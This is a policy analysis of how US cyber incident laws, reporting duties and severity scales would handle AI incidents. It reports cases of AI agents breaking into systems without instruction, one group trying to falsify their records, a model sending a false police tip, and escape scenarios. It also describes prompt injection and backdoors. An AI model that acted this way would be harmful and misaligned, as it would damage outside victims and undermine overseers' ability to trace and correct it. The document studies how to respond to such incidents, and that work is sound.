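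The first half of the argument is wrong about PPD-41's definitions. The directive begins by listing "malfunction, human error, and acts of nature" alongside malicious activity as dangers to the country's networks. It defines a significant cyber incident by a list of harms, none of which depends on who caused it. Even "threat source" need not mean an attacker, since NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment also uses the term for accidents and equipment failures. The phrase "without lawful authority" in Section 3552 suggests a culprit more strongly, but the section also covers violations of security policy, which can be accidental.

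Some of the procedures, however, are designed for incidents with an attacker. PPD-41 gives the Justice Department the lead on threat response because significant incidents will often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". A December 2016 draft of the NCIRP, an earlier version of the CISA plan now in force, lists 14 core capabilities. Most, such as planning and public warning, are useful in any emergency, but "Interdiction and Disruption" applies only when there is someone to disrupt.

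Threat response would help somewhat in case C, because the FBI could still gather evidence. But PPD-41 describes investigators working at the affected entity's site, and the best evidence would be at the developer's site. If the developer refused to hand it over, the FBI would normally need a subpoena or warrant, which requires a criminal inquiry, and it may be unclear whether anyone has committed a crime. Pursuing the attacker would mean getting the developer to switch off its agents.

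Intelligence support would play a smaller role, because intelligence agencies know about foreign governments and criminal groups and are unlikely to have much information on an American company's internal tests. They could check whether a foreign service had tampered with the model. If developers supplied the data, the agencies could also compare incidents across companies, which is close to the trend analysis PPD-41 already assigns them.

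Sanctions would do almost nothing. The main US cyber sanctions order, which President Obama signed in April 2015, lets the Treasury freeze the assets of people behind serious malicious cyber activity from abroad. An AI model has no assets, and an American developer's tests do not come from abroad. Prosecution faces the problem of intent that arose after the Hugging Face attack. Both tools are also meant to deter, which works only on people who can weigh the threat. An AI company's managers can be deterred from careless testing, but the tools for that are negligence suits and regulation, which take months or years and are not part of the cyber response plans.

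Asset response does not require an adversary. A hospital with damaged servers needs the same repairs whether a criminal or a badly supervised AI agent broke in, and CISA can warn other hospitals about the weakness. In case D, however, asset response can help only if the model has found flaws that software companies can repair.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The United States has already had a major computer emergency without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The outage disrupted airlines, banks and retailers around the world, and CrowdStrike emphasised that it was neither a security incident nor a cyberattack, according to Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response*.

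The CrowdStrike outage was still a cyber incident under PPD-41, because an event conducted through a network had made computers unavailable. It is less clear whether the outage met the definition in section 3552, because customers had authorised CrowdStrike to update their machines, though not to crash them. Anyone applying PPD-41 to an AI emergency should therefore give little weight to a developer's statement that "this was not a cyberattack", since the plan may apply even if the statement is true.

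CISA issued a public alert the same day, saying it was working with CrowdStrike, other levels of government and infrastructure operators to assess the effects and support repairs. It also warned that criminals were exploiting the confusion with phishing messages. This was ordinary asset response, and CISA did not have to wait for anyone to identify a culprit.

It is unclear from the public record whether agencies formed a Unified Coordination Group or used PPD-41's other procedures for significant incidents. If they did not, they may have thought the procedures unnecessary because the cause was known and the company was already fixing it. The outage is therefore good evidence that CISA can help when there is no attacker, but we can learn little from it about the rest of the PPD-41 structure.

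The CrowdStrike outage was also an easier problem than case C in two respects. CrowdStrike knew that the update was its own, and it removed the cause of the outage by withdrawing the faulty file in less than 90 minutes, although technicians had to repair many machines by hand. AI agents may keep going and find new routes, and their developer may not know that its agents are responsible.

### What attribution means when an AI system acts

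Attribution in a cyber incident means establishing who carried out the attack. Investigators compare the attackers' code, servers and choice of targets with earlier attacks, and they draw on secret intelligence. The government can then use the finding to support an indictment, sanctions or a diplomatic protest. Attribution can take months without holding up repairs. The United States took about four months to formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds intrusions, which came to light in December 2020.

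In case C, investigators need to establish which model acted, on whose instruction, and why. Identifying the model is urgent because responders need to know which test runs and copies to stop. In July 2026, identifying it took records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. PPD-41 places attribution under threat response, which the FBI leads, but containment depends on identifying the model. An AI annex could assign that task to CISA and the developer, with help from CAISI, and set a deadline in hours.

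Whether someone instructed the agent to act as it did determines whether there is a suspect. Ordinary security logs may do little to answer this, because an intruder usually shows up as someone using access they should not have, while an agent can misuse access that its operator gave it on purpose. Eurasia Review's article gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. If it places one, the account and the tool are both legitimate, and only the agent's instructions show that it has gone too far. Investigators therefore need the text of the task and a record of everything the agent read, most of which the developer or operator holds.

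The victim's own logs can confirm what the agent did, if they still exist. The TechRadar article notes that companies often keep such logs for 90 days, while Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. A company that kept logs for only 90 days would therefore have deleted its record of the breach before Google confirmed it. The article's author sells security services and has an interest in persuading companies to keep more data, but this point depends only on the two time periods.

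The reason the model acted usually takes the longest to establish, and it matters most for deciding when the developer can safely use the model again. Participants in a NIST workshop noted that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, says existing incident frameworks do not adequately address "unobservable decision rationales". Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read much of the agents' reasoning but could still only infer the motive.

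### The word "uninstructed"

Under the definition in the October guidance, an action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page, email or file redirects an agent that reads it. It also excludes backdoored models, in which someone has planted a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In both cases, the agencies treat the agent as having followed an attacker's instructions.

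The exclusion is defensible because prompt injection and backdoors are attacks on an AI system, so they belong with incidents in which AI is the target, which is where Raunak and Cihon list prompt injection. The TechRadar article calls the exclusion a blind spot. The gap is small for a national plan that covers both cyber and control incidents, because a hijacked agent that breaks into a hospital's systems has still caused a cyber incident. A company that adopts only the October guidance has more reason to worry, because it may write a procedure for agents that misbehave on their own but none for agents that someone has hijacked.

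A more practical objection is that responders will not know which kind of event they are facing. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a sponsored BleepingComputer article in which an expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, raised this objection. The expert argued that an agent's intent is usually unknown during an incident. Investigators have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, and in such a log a misled agent looks like a hijacked software account working unusually fast.

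The Hugging Face attack bears this out, since a responder relying on the company's first disclosure would have chosen case A.

Strictly, the definition depends on what instructions the agent received, so nobody has to determine its intent. This makes the problem easier for the developer than for the victim, because a developer with complete records can search them for hostile text, perhaps within hours. A backdoor is much harder to rule out, because the input that triggers it may look harmless and investigators may have to examine the model and its training data.

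Classification is also harder when agents take instructions from other agents. The OpenAI agents that took assignments from a coordinating agent all belonged to the same operator, so it makes sense to treat the group as uninstructed. But if one company's stray agent leaves a message that redirects another company's agent, it is unclear whether the first agent is an "adversarial source" under the guidance's definition.

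The usual reply is that the classification doesn't matter at first, because responders should take the same steps whatever the cause: stop the agent, cancel the passwords and keys it has used, preserve the records and warn the victims. Brennen's advice supports this. Because it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, she recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it.

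The reply holds for the first few hours and for the agent doing the damage, but it weakens once responders have to decide what else to stop. If hostile text on a website redirected the agent, other companies' agents may be reading the same page, so responders urgently need to warn those companies and get the page taken down. If the model has a backdoor, every copy is suspect, including the copies customers use. If the agent acted without instruction, the developer should look first at other runs of the same model and at models with similar training.

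The cause also affects whether responders should act openly. Police and intelligence agencies sometimes leave an intruder in place for a while to learn who is behind the attack, and Brennen includes guidance on "surveillance vs. interdiction" among the subjects an AI incident policy should cover. Watching is less useful with an agent that no one instructed, because there is no one to identify, though it might reveal other agents taking part. If someone planted a backdoor, that person could work for the developer, so investigators would have to be careful about which employees handled the evidence.

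The developer's own classification should not be final either. A company whose agent has attacked a hospital looks better if an outsider hijacked the agent than if the agent acted unprompted. Most claims of hijacking may be honest, but the company making them will also hold most of the evidence.

NIST's plan to treat attacks on AI separately from misuse and malfunction could make early classification more important than it needs to be. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the two categories may become Parts A and B of NIST's updated response guide, with a separate document for highly capable agents that exceed their task in training and evaluation. The division makes sense for people writing standards, but responders would have to know the cause of an incident before they knew which guidance to use.

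A national plan can avoid this by basing the decision to respond on an event's effects. Officials would begin the response if the event met either the cyber or the control definition, record the cause as unknown, and set a time, perhaps 24 hours later, to review whether the developer's records show that someone instructed the system. Case D needs its own entry condition because a test result is not an attack, whether or not anyone instructed the system.

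## Getting a prompt report from the company that knows

Agencies can't respond to an incident until they know about it, and a private company usually knows first. US cyber policy relies on two laws to get companies to disclose what they know. One will require victims in important industries to report serious break-ins. The other protects companies that choose to share information about threats. Neither clearly requires anything of a developer whose AI agents have broken into someone else's systems.

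### The 72-hour rule for victims

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, the year after the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. Once the rule implementing the act takes effect, a covered company must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened. The company must also report a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying, and update its reports as it learns more, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

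CISA's 2024 draft of the rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, health care, finance and information technology, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). It generally exempts small businesses, but some categories, such as hospitals and certain defence contractors, would have to report whatever their size. An industry executive told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that CISA will be able to issue subpoenas and that the government can go to court to enforce the rule.

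These requirements are not yet in force. CISA missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and two later targets before sending the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and National Law Review expects the rule to take effect early in 2027. Until then, federal civilian agencies must report incidents under separate requirements, while CISA encourages other organisations to report voluntarily.

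More than four and a half years after Congress passed CIRCIA, no company has had to file a report under it. Much of the delay comes from a dispute over how much the rule would burden companies. *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, called the draft "not good" and said he had wanted one reporting rule to replace the many that companies already face. House appropriators, also under Republican leadership, told CISA to hurry. An AI reporting law that left its details to a later rule could be delayed for the same reason.

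### Who reports when an AI agent does the damage

CIRCIA requires a covered company to report a covered incident that it "experiences". The incident must jeopardise a computer system or its information "without lawful authority", and its effects must be substantial. If a developer's agent breaks into an electricity company and causes serious disruption, the electricity company must report. But if the developer's own network is working normally, the developer has experienced no incident and does not have to report, even if it alone knows which model was responsible.

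A developer might have to report an attack by its own agents if the attack also damaged its own systems. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so a large AI developer is probably a covered company. If the draft rule had been in force in July 2026, the agents' break-in at OpenAI's own research systems might have counted as a substantial incident at OpenAI, with a report due within days. OpenAI could have argued that its own agents, running on its own machines, did not act "without lawful authority". Even if it lost that argument, it would have had to report because of the damage at OpenAI, and would have had no such duty if the agents had attacked only outsiders.

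CIRCIA also does not cover some victims, such as a foreign government or a police department that receives a false tip through a system that is working properly.

Reports from victims would still help. On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed version of its voluntary reporting form, which uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods so that analysts can spot connections between incidents. If several victims described the same unusual behaviour, CISA might infer a common source before any developer came forward, although the developer could tell it directly.

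### Legal protection for companies that share

Lawyers usually call the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 "CISA 2015" to distinguish it from the agency with the same initials. The act lets companies monitor their networks for threats and voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators", such as the technical traces of an attack, with each other and with the government. A company that follows the act's procedures gets an antitrust exemption, keeps its attorney-client privilege and receives confidential treatment for its commercial information, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The act also shields companies from liability for monitoring that follows its terms, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025).

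As of early December 2026, the law was due to expire on 11 December. It had expired on 30 September 2025 and lapsed twice before Congress renewed it retroactively in February 2026, and a stopgap funding bill extended it again in September. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version when MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) appeared in November.

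A response plan should therefore specify what happens if the law has lapsed. Congress may restore the protection retroactively, as it did in February, but a company's lawyers cannot count on that when they must decide within hours what to hand over.

Even when it is in force, the law covers some kinds of AI information more clearly than others. A developer that tells CISA which flaws its agents exploited and which internet addresses they used is sharing ordinary threat information. A transcript of the model's reasoning or a description of its training less clearly qualifies. The act also protects only the sharing, not the conduct that led to it, so a victim could still sue the developer over the break-in, which is probably what the developer's lawyers fear most.

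### Reporting duties written for AI

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded that no federal law clearly requires AI companies to report agents that break out of their limits. Two US states and the European Union have passed laws that partly address the problem. A third state, Illinois, has a law similar to New York's, and both take effect at the start of 2027.

| Source of the duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
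|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | A "critical safety incident", which in most cases means death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police when danger is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
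| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
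| US federal channel (no binding law) | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately, according to the White House | Federal officials, through a process still being designed | None specified |

The triggers for reporting matter more than the deadlines, because a short deadline is useless for an event the law does not cover. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met that threshold.

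The same weakness appears when a model is stolen (case B). California's definition covers the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, and by then the most useful time for a warning has passed. CIRCIA may work better here, since the developer is the victim of an ordinary break-in.

EU law is also vague about when a developer must report an incident. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. As Fischer and Presta explain, the attack arguably fell outside the legal definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the listed harms. European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, is clearer. Developers that sign have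 five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on 16 October asking developers to notify the government and affected parties. They also recommended channels for outsiders to report problems to the developer, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). This is sensible because a victim may notice an agent before its developer does. But the guidance is voluntary, and the White House accord that AI companies signed in September neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets deadlines, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026).

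### How long companies took to detect and to notify

Every deadline that runs from discovery excludes the time before anyone notices the incident. Three cases from 2026 show how long that can be.

An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system on 18 June, and OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month after discovering the breach, which puts the discovery around 10 August, roughly 54 days after the event. OpenAI sent the notice to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

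Anthropic said that its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, sent on 18 July, went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. That puts the discovery on about 28 September. The Polish broadcaster RMF24, in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, also dates the discovery of a group of Anthropic incidents, including this one, to late September. Anthropic published a report on 9 October, about 11 days after the discovery. It is unclear when the company told the police.

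In the Google case, it is harder to tell how much of the delay came after the company knew. TechRadar counts roughly four months from May, when Gemini breached three companies during an outside laboratory's test, to Google's confirmation. Fischer and Presta say the company waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Both accounts can be right if Google learned of the breach around July, but neither gives that date. Nor do they establish when the three companies found out, which matters more for the response than the date of the press coverage.

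A 72-hour deadline would have brought the Australian notice forward by almost four weeks, but the notice would still have arrived about eight weeks after the breach. In Philadelphia, the deadline would have cut about one week from a 12-week delay. A notification law can therefore remove only part of the delay. Developers also need to monitor for incidents and keep records that connect each one to a particular model. GovAI's brief recommends requirements for more reliable attribution of agents and for the data that developers must keep.

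Notification can be much faster, as when OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it identified the agents as its own. One difference is that OpenAI was already dealing with Hugging Face as a customer, while it evidently had no such contact in Canberra. Governments could cheaply provide a contact by publishing one address for AI incidents that someone monitors at all hours, as national CERTs already do for cyber incidents.

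### The Super Intelligence Force's demand for reports

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created on 4 October, had its first case within days. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the model was meant to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

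The next day the Force declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) broke the news in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the Force called this a national security obligation and not a voluntary step, but named no penalties or means of enforcement. The Force is not a regulator, and there is no sign that its statement rests on a statute.

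The government still has leverage to back the demand. The administration already has a say over when the most powerful models are released, and one of the Force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI companies over such incidents. A company that wants approval for its next model therefore has good reason to keep the government informed, and much more reason than a company that wants nothing from it.

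At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force's 120 days run from that meeting to mid-February 2027, and the members did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days after the meeting, Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, described the Anthropic case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said in an interview that MeriTalk (2026) summarised.

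By 12 November Michael could report progress on national standards for developers' incident reports. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the members also discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure providers to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software company Emergent, claimed that the task force had urged agencies to limit, for at least 12 months, the liability of AI companies that report incidents. CNA's account mentions such relief only for infrastructure providers, so a developer should not rely on the claim.

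On 3 December, officials and the companies that had signed the accord agreed on dates for hiring outside auditors and introducing internal controls. The White House's summary, as given in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), includes no commitment on reporting incidents.

### The case for and against a legal duty

Voluntary disclosure has been slow and patchy. Companies often revealed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. There are also too many incidents to leave disclosure to the companies' discretion. According to TechRadar, four developers disclosed roughly 30 between July and October, and about half affected someone outside the company. Hoefer argues that governments will handle AI harms better if everyone works from a shared factual record. The more urgent reason for reporting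 in an emergency is that other organisations may be exposed to the same agents and cannot protect themselves if the developer stays silent.

The developers' main objection is that early reports can be wrong. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The slides describe the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers with an obvious interest in longer deadlines, but the point is reasonable. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, reached a different view of the agents' main motive from the one OpenAI first gave.

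This is a reason not to demand a full explanation quickly, but a first notice doesn't need one. It can give the affected systems, the model if known, whether the activity has stopped, and a person to call. The rest can follow later. CIRCIA already works this way, with a prompt report followed by supplements. OpenAI's apology to Australia points to the same arrangement.

Legal exposure is a harder problem, because a developer that reports promptly may be giving evidence to the Federal Trade Commission or to a victim's lawyers. Ferguson helps to lead both the commission's investigation and the body asking companies to be candid, which is awkward. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences for companies that report early. CIRCIA offers a model. It largely bars regulators from punishing a company with information obtained solely through its report, though the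 underlying facts can still be investigated by other means. A similar limit for AI would encourage companies to report early without excusing careless testing.

GovAI would also extend mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The case for covering training and evaluation is strong, because most of the incidents discussed here happened there. Near-misses need more care because, although they reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt, thousands of minor reports could bury an urgent one. The emergency channel could take only incidents that are still going on or have affected outsiders, while near-misses go into a slower system for learning from them. Dangerous capabilities that have caused no incident need a separate reporting trigger.

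A new legal duty would probably have to come from Congress, where earlier bills, including one on AI incident reporting, have stalled, according to Delo. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December there were three serious bills to create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Such a regulator could enforce a reporting duty, but emergency reports should still reach CISA and the FBI at the same time, because those are the agencies that can warn and help victims.

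Even a well-drafted reporting duty on frontier developers would miss some incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available AI models, running on local machines, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. Whoever released such a model may not know that someone is using it, and the person running the worm won't report it. The first useful report will then have to come from a victim, which is how CERTs have learned of worms since 1988.

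## Rating severity and starting a national response

Once a report arrives, officials have to judge how serious the event is. Their rating affects how fast agencies act, how much staff and money they commit, and how senior the people in charge are. PPD-41 provides a six-level scale described in words, and CISA has a separate method that produces a numerical score. Both work best when someone has already broken into a computer system.

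### The Cyber Incident Severity Schema

The scale in PPD-41 is called the Cyber Incident Severity Schema. The 2016 plan that CISA publishes defines the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to critical infrastructure on a wide scale, to national government or to American lives |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect on health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
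| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on any of these, or on public confidence |
| 2 | Medium | May affect any of them |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect any of them |
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

Public confidence is a criterion for level 3 but not for level 4. An AI scare that alarmed the public but did no other damage could therefore count as a significant incident, but it could not be rated above level 3.

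The schema has two more columns to help officials choose a level. "Observed actions" records how far an attack has gone. CSIS's *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea* lists the stages as preparation, engagement, presence and effect. Sending the target a malicious email counts as engagement, and being inside its network counts as presence. "Intended consequence" covers what the attacker wants to achieve, from a nuisance such as defacing a website up to physical damage. Officials must also consider the scope and scale of the incident, so an intrusion at one small firm does not by itself justify a high rating.

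The second column works poorly for AI agents. In July 2026 the agents apparently wanted to learn how a test was scored, and knowing that is almost no help in judging the damage they could do to Hugging Face. When a developer discovers a dangerous capability that nobody has used (case D), both columns are empty.

Plans that combine cyber and physical emergencies should also account for the fact that the cyber severity scale and the federal scale for activating the national disaster coordination centre are numbered in opposite directions. Level 1 is the worst disaster but nearly the mildest cyber incident.

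### Who sets the level, and what level 3 triggers

Under the December 2024 draft of the NCIRP, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group (the White House committee for cyber incidents) would set an incident's severity level by consensus. If they disagreed, the National Security Council would decide. The agencies would consider the effect on the country, threat intelligence, the geopolitical context and advice from the agency responsible for the affected industry. An AI annex could add test results for AI models, which are not on that list, and NIST's AI testing centre could supply or check them.

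The draft would also apply some of its procedures at level 2, whereas the 2016 plan mainly covers significant incidents, which start at level 3. At level 3, CISA expects that agencies will typically use the whole plan, and they may set up a Unified Coordination Group (UCG).

A level 3 rating does not automatically create a UCG. The National Security Council or the Cyber Response Group can call for one, as can two or more of the group's agencies jointly. PPD-41 requires one only when a significant incident affects infrastructure companies that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as ones where an attack could cause a regional or national catastrophe. Anyone drafting an AI plan should check whether those companies include any frontier developers.

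CISA describes the schema as a qualitative baseline for discussion, not a tool for calculating risk, and many industries have their own versions. *Categorizing and Assessing Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a brief from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, pointed out that PPD-41 supplies no standard method for ranking incidents from 0 to 5. Two agencies can therefore reasonably choose different levels based on the same facts. This is more likely with AI incidents because agencies have few past cases to compare.

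### How CISA calculates a score

CISA's own tool, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS), is more mechanical and uses the eight factors in the table below. According to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, the organisation reporting an incident describes the effect on its services and data, how hard recovery will be, and where in its network the activity occurred. CISA's analysts judge the type of attacker, the dependence of other sectors on the victim, and the potential national impact. They base the remaining factor, observed activity, on the method of attack if they know it.

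CISA multiplies the score for each answer by the weight of its factor and adds the results to get a weighted average between 0 and 100, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies. This average determines the incident's priority band. The bands match the schema's levels, except that CISA divides the baseline into "minor" and "negligible". Analysts can also consider whether several incidents belong to one campaign, which would matter if one AI model were behind many small break-ins.

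Federal civilian agencies must notify CISA within an hour of identifying an incident, and CISA promises to rate its severity within another hour. If the rating is High, CISA suggests that the agency declare a "major incident". A major incident automatically counts as significant under PPD-41, and the agency must report it to Congress within seven days. CISA does not promise private companies a rating within an hour.

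The weights that CISA uses and the scores that separate its bands do not appear to be public. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an official calculator, shows the method but carries a warning that its settings are notional and differ from the agency's own. Outsiders can therefore follow the arithmetic but cannot reproduce an official score.

### Two illustrative scores

The scores below are illustrative, not official. They weight all eight factors equally and space each factor's possible answers evenly from 0 to 100, in CISA's order. Blank answers count as zero, as they do in the demonstration calculator. The last two factors depend on analysis that CISA does not publish, so both get a neutral 50.

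| Factor | Hugging Face break-in | Dangerous capability, no victim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact (effect on services) | 86: administrator access to critical systems | 0: no effect |
| Information impact (data lost or damaged) | 86: core credentials taken | 0: no effect |
| Recoverability (time and help needed) | 33: predictable, with extra resources | 0: nothing to recover |
| Location of activity (depth in the network) | 33: network management systems | 0: no location |
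| Observed activity (stage of the attack) | 100: effect, because agents took code and credentials | 0: no attack |
| Actor characterisation (type of attacker) | 0: left blank | 0: no attacker |
| Cross-sector dependency | 50: assumed | 50: assumed, for the developer |
| Potential impact | 50: assumed | 50: assumed, for the developer |
| **Average** | **54.8** | **12.5** |

Several of the Hugging Face entries are debatable. The score would be 46.4 if a rater judged that the company could recover with its existing resources and that the agents had only reached the "presence" stage.

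Leaving the attacker field blank makes a bigger difference. The attacker was unknown at first and turned out to be a company's software acting without instructions, which is not an obvious type of attacker. If the attacker were a hostile state and CISA gave it the maximum score for that field, the same damage would rate 67.3. Extra points for a state make sense when they reflect a greater chance of further attacks, but uninstructed agents may also keep attacking, and leaving the field blank scores them as the least worrying type of attacker.

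Raising potential impact from 50 to 100 moves the Hugging Face score from 54.8 to 61.0 and the discovery's score from 12.5 to 18.8. Even if cross-sector dependency also rose to 100, the discovery would reach only 25. Its other six factors are scored zero, so under any weighting its score can't exceed the combined weight of these two.

Those two factors also don't measure the harm a developer's new AI model could do if misused. CISA defines potential impact as the national effect of "a total loss of service from the affected entity", which for an AI developer means the disruption if its products went offline. Strictly, an unused capability has no affected entity, so both factors should be blank and the score should be zero.

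Theft of a dangerous model (case B) also scores low. The closest entry for information impact is "proprietary information breach", which covers trade secrets. It scores 43 on the scale used here, less than the 57 for destroying a non-critical computer system. Analysts could raise the overall score through other factors, but none of them measures what the thieves can do with the model.

Officials could still act on a discovery with a low NCISS score, since the Cyber Response Group can choose a higher level on its own judgement. NCISS is a tool for sorting reported incidents, and by that standard a discovery with no victim deserves a low priority. But busy officials might mistake the score for a measure of how urgent the discovery is.

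### Harm that is only forecast

The schema's wording allows more use of forecasts than the scoring system does. An incident is at level 3 if serious harm is likely, even if none has occurred. Officials could therefore assign level 3 or higher to software flaws found by a model before anyone exploits them, but the definition of a cyber incident would still exclude a model's skill in biology.

Other countries' scales also depend on impact. The top category in *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, a guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is for attacks that disrupt essential services for a sustained period or affect national security, with severe economic or social consequences or deaths. The Cyber Policy Portal lists the American levels alongside a French scale that runs from negligible to extreme impact.

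Rating severity by observed damage is sensible for most cyber incidents, because responders can raise the rating as the damage grows and they learn more. The approach fails when the easy and effective measures are available only before the damage occurs. For example, a company that could have delayed a model's release cannot recall the model once its weights are on the internet.

### Ratings based on how hard recovery would be

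Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a different basis. He considers only events in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and sorts them first by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be impossible, a response plan is no use, and the effort should go into preventing such a situation. For events in which recovery is still possible, he sets out three severity classes, each with its own measures:

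- Class 0 needs no significant restrictions on infrastructure. Responders might isolate a system or, at most, shut down a single data centre.
- Class 1 justifies significant restrictions, such as shutting down groups of computers or cloud regions, cutting network connections or recalling robots.
- Class 2 justifies widespread emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure, including electricity.

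The kind of event then determines how responders apply the measures. If an AI system is working against human control, officials escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. If people have lost control by accident, for instance because many systems are reacting to one another too quickly for anyone to intervene, automatic circuit breakers cut the systems off. Stock exchanges use similar circuit breakers to halt trading during a crash.

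This approach has an advantage during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has just escaped but still depends on computers that responders can identify. The system may have done little damage, so the incident would get a modest score under NCISS. But responders should act then, because recovery becomes much harder once the system has spread. The Hugging Face break-in is closer to the opposite case. It was serious for the victim, but OpenAI could stop the agents by shutting down work on its own systems, so the event would probably be in Class 0 or below the threshold for loss of control.

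As a rating method, though, the proposal is incomplete. Gruetzemacher defines each class by the response that the incident merits, so officials need to know how drastic a response is justified before they can choose a class. Most of the evidence for that choice would come from detection and verification, which he leaves outside the paper's scope. Responders may also not know at first whether a system is resisting them. In July, the agents coordinated in ways their developer had not intended, which looked like an accident, but they also tried to falsify their records, which looked like resistance. The classes also do not cover a dangerous capability that is still safely inside the laboratory. The proposal's most useful part for a national plan is its question about how much harder recovery will become if the response is delayed by a day.

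### The cost of false alarms

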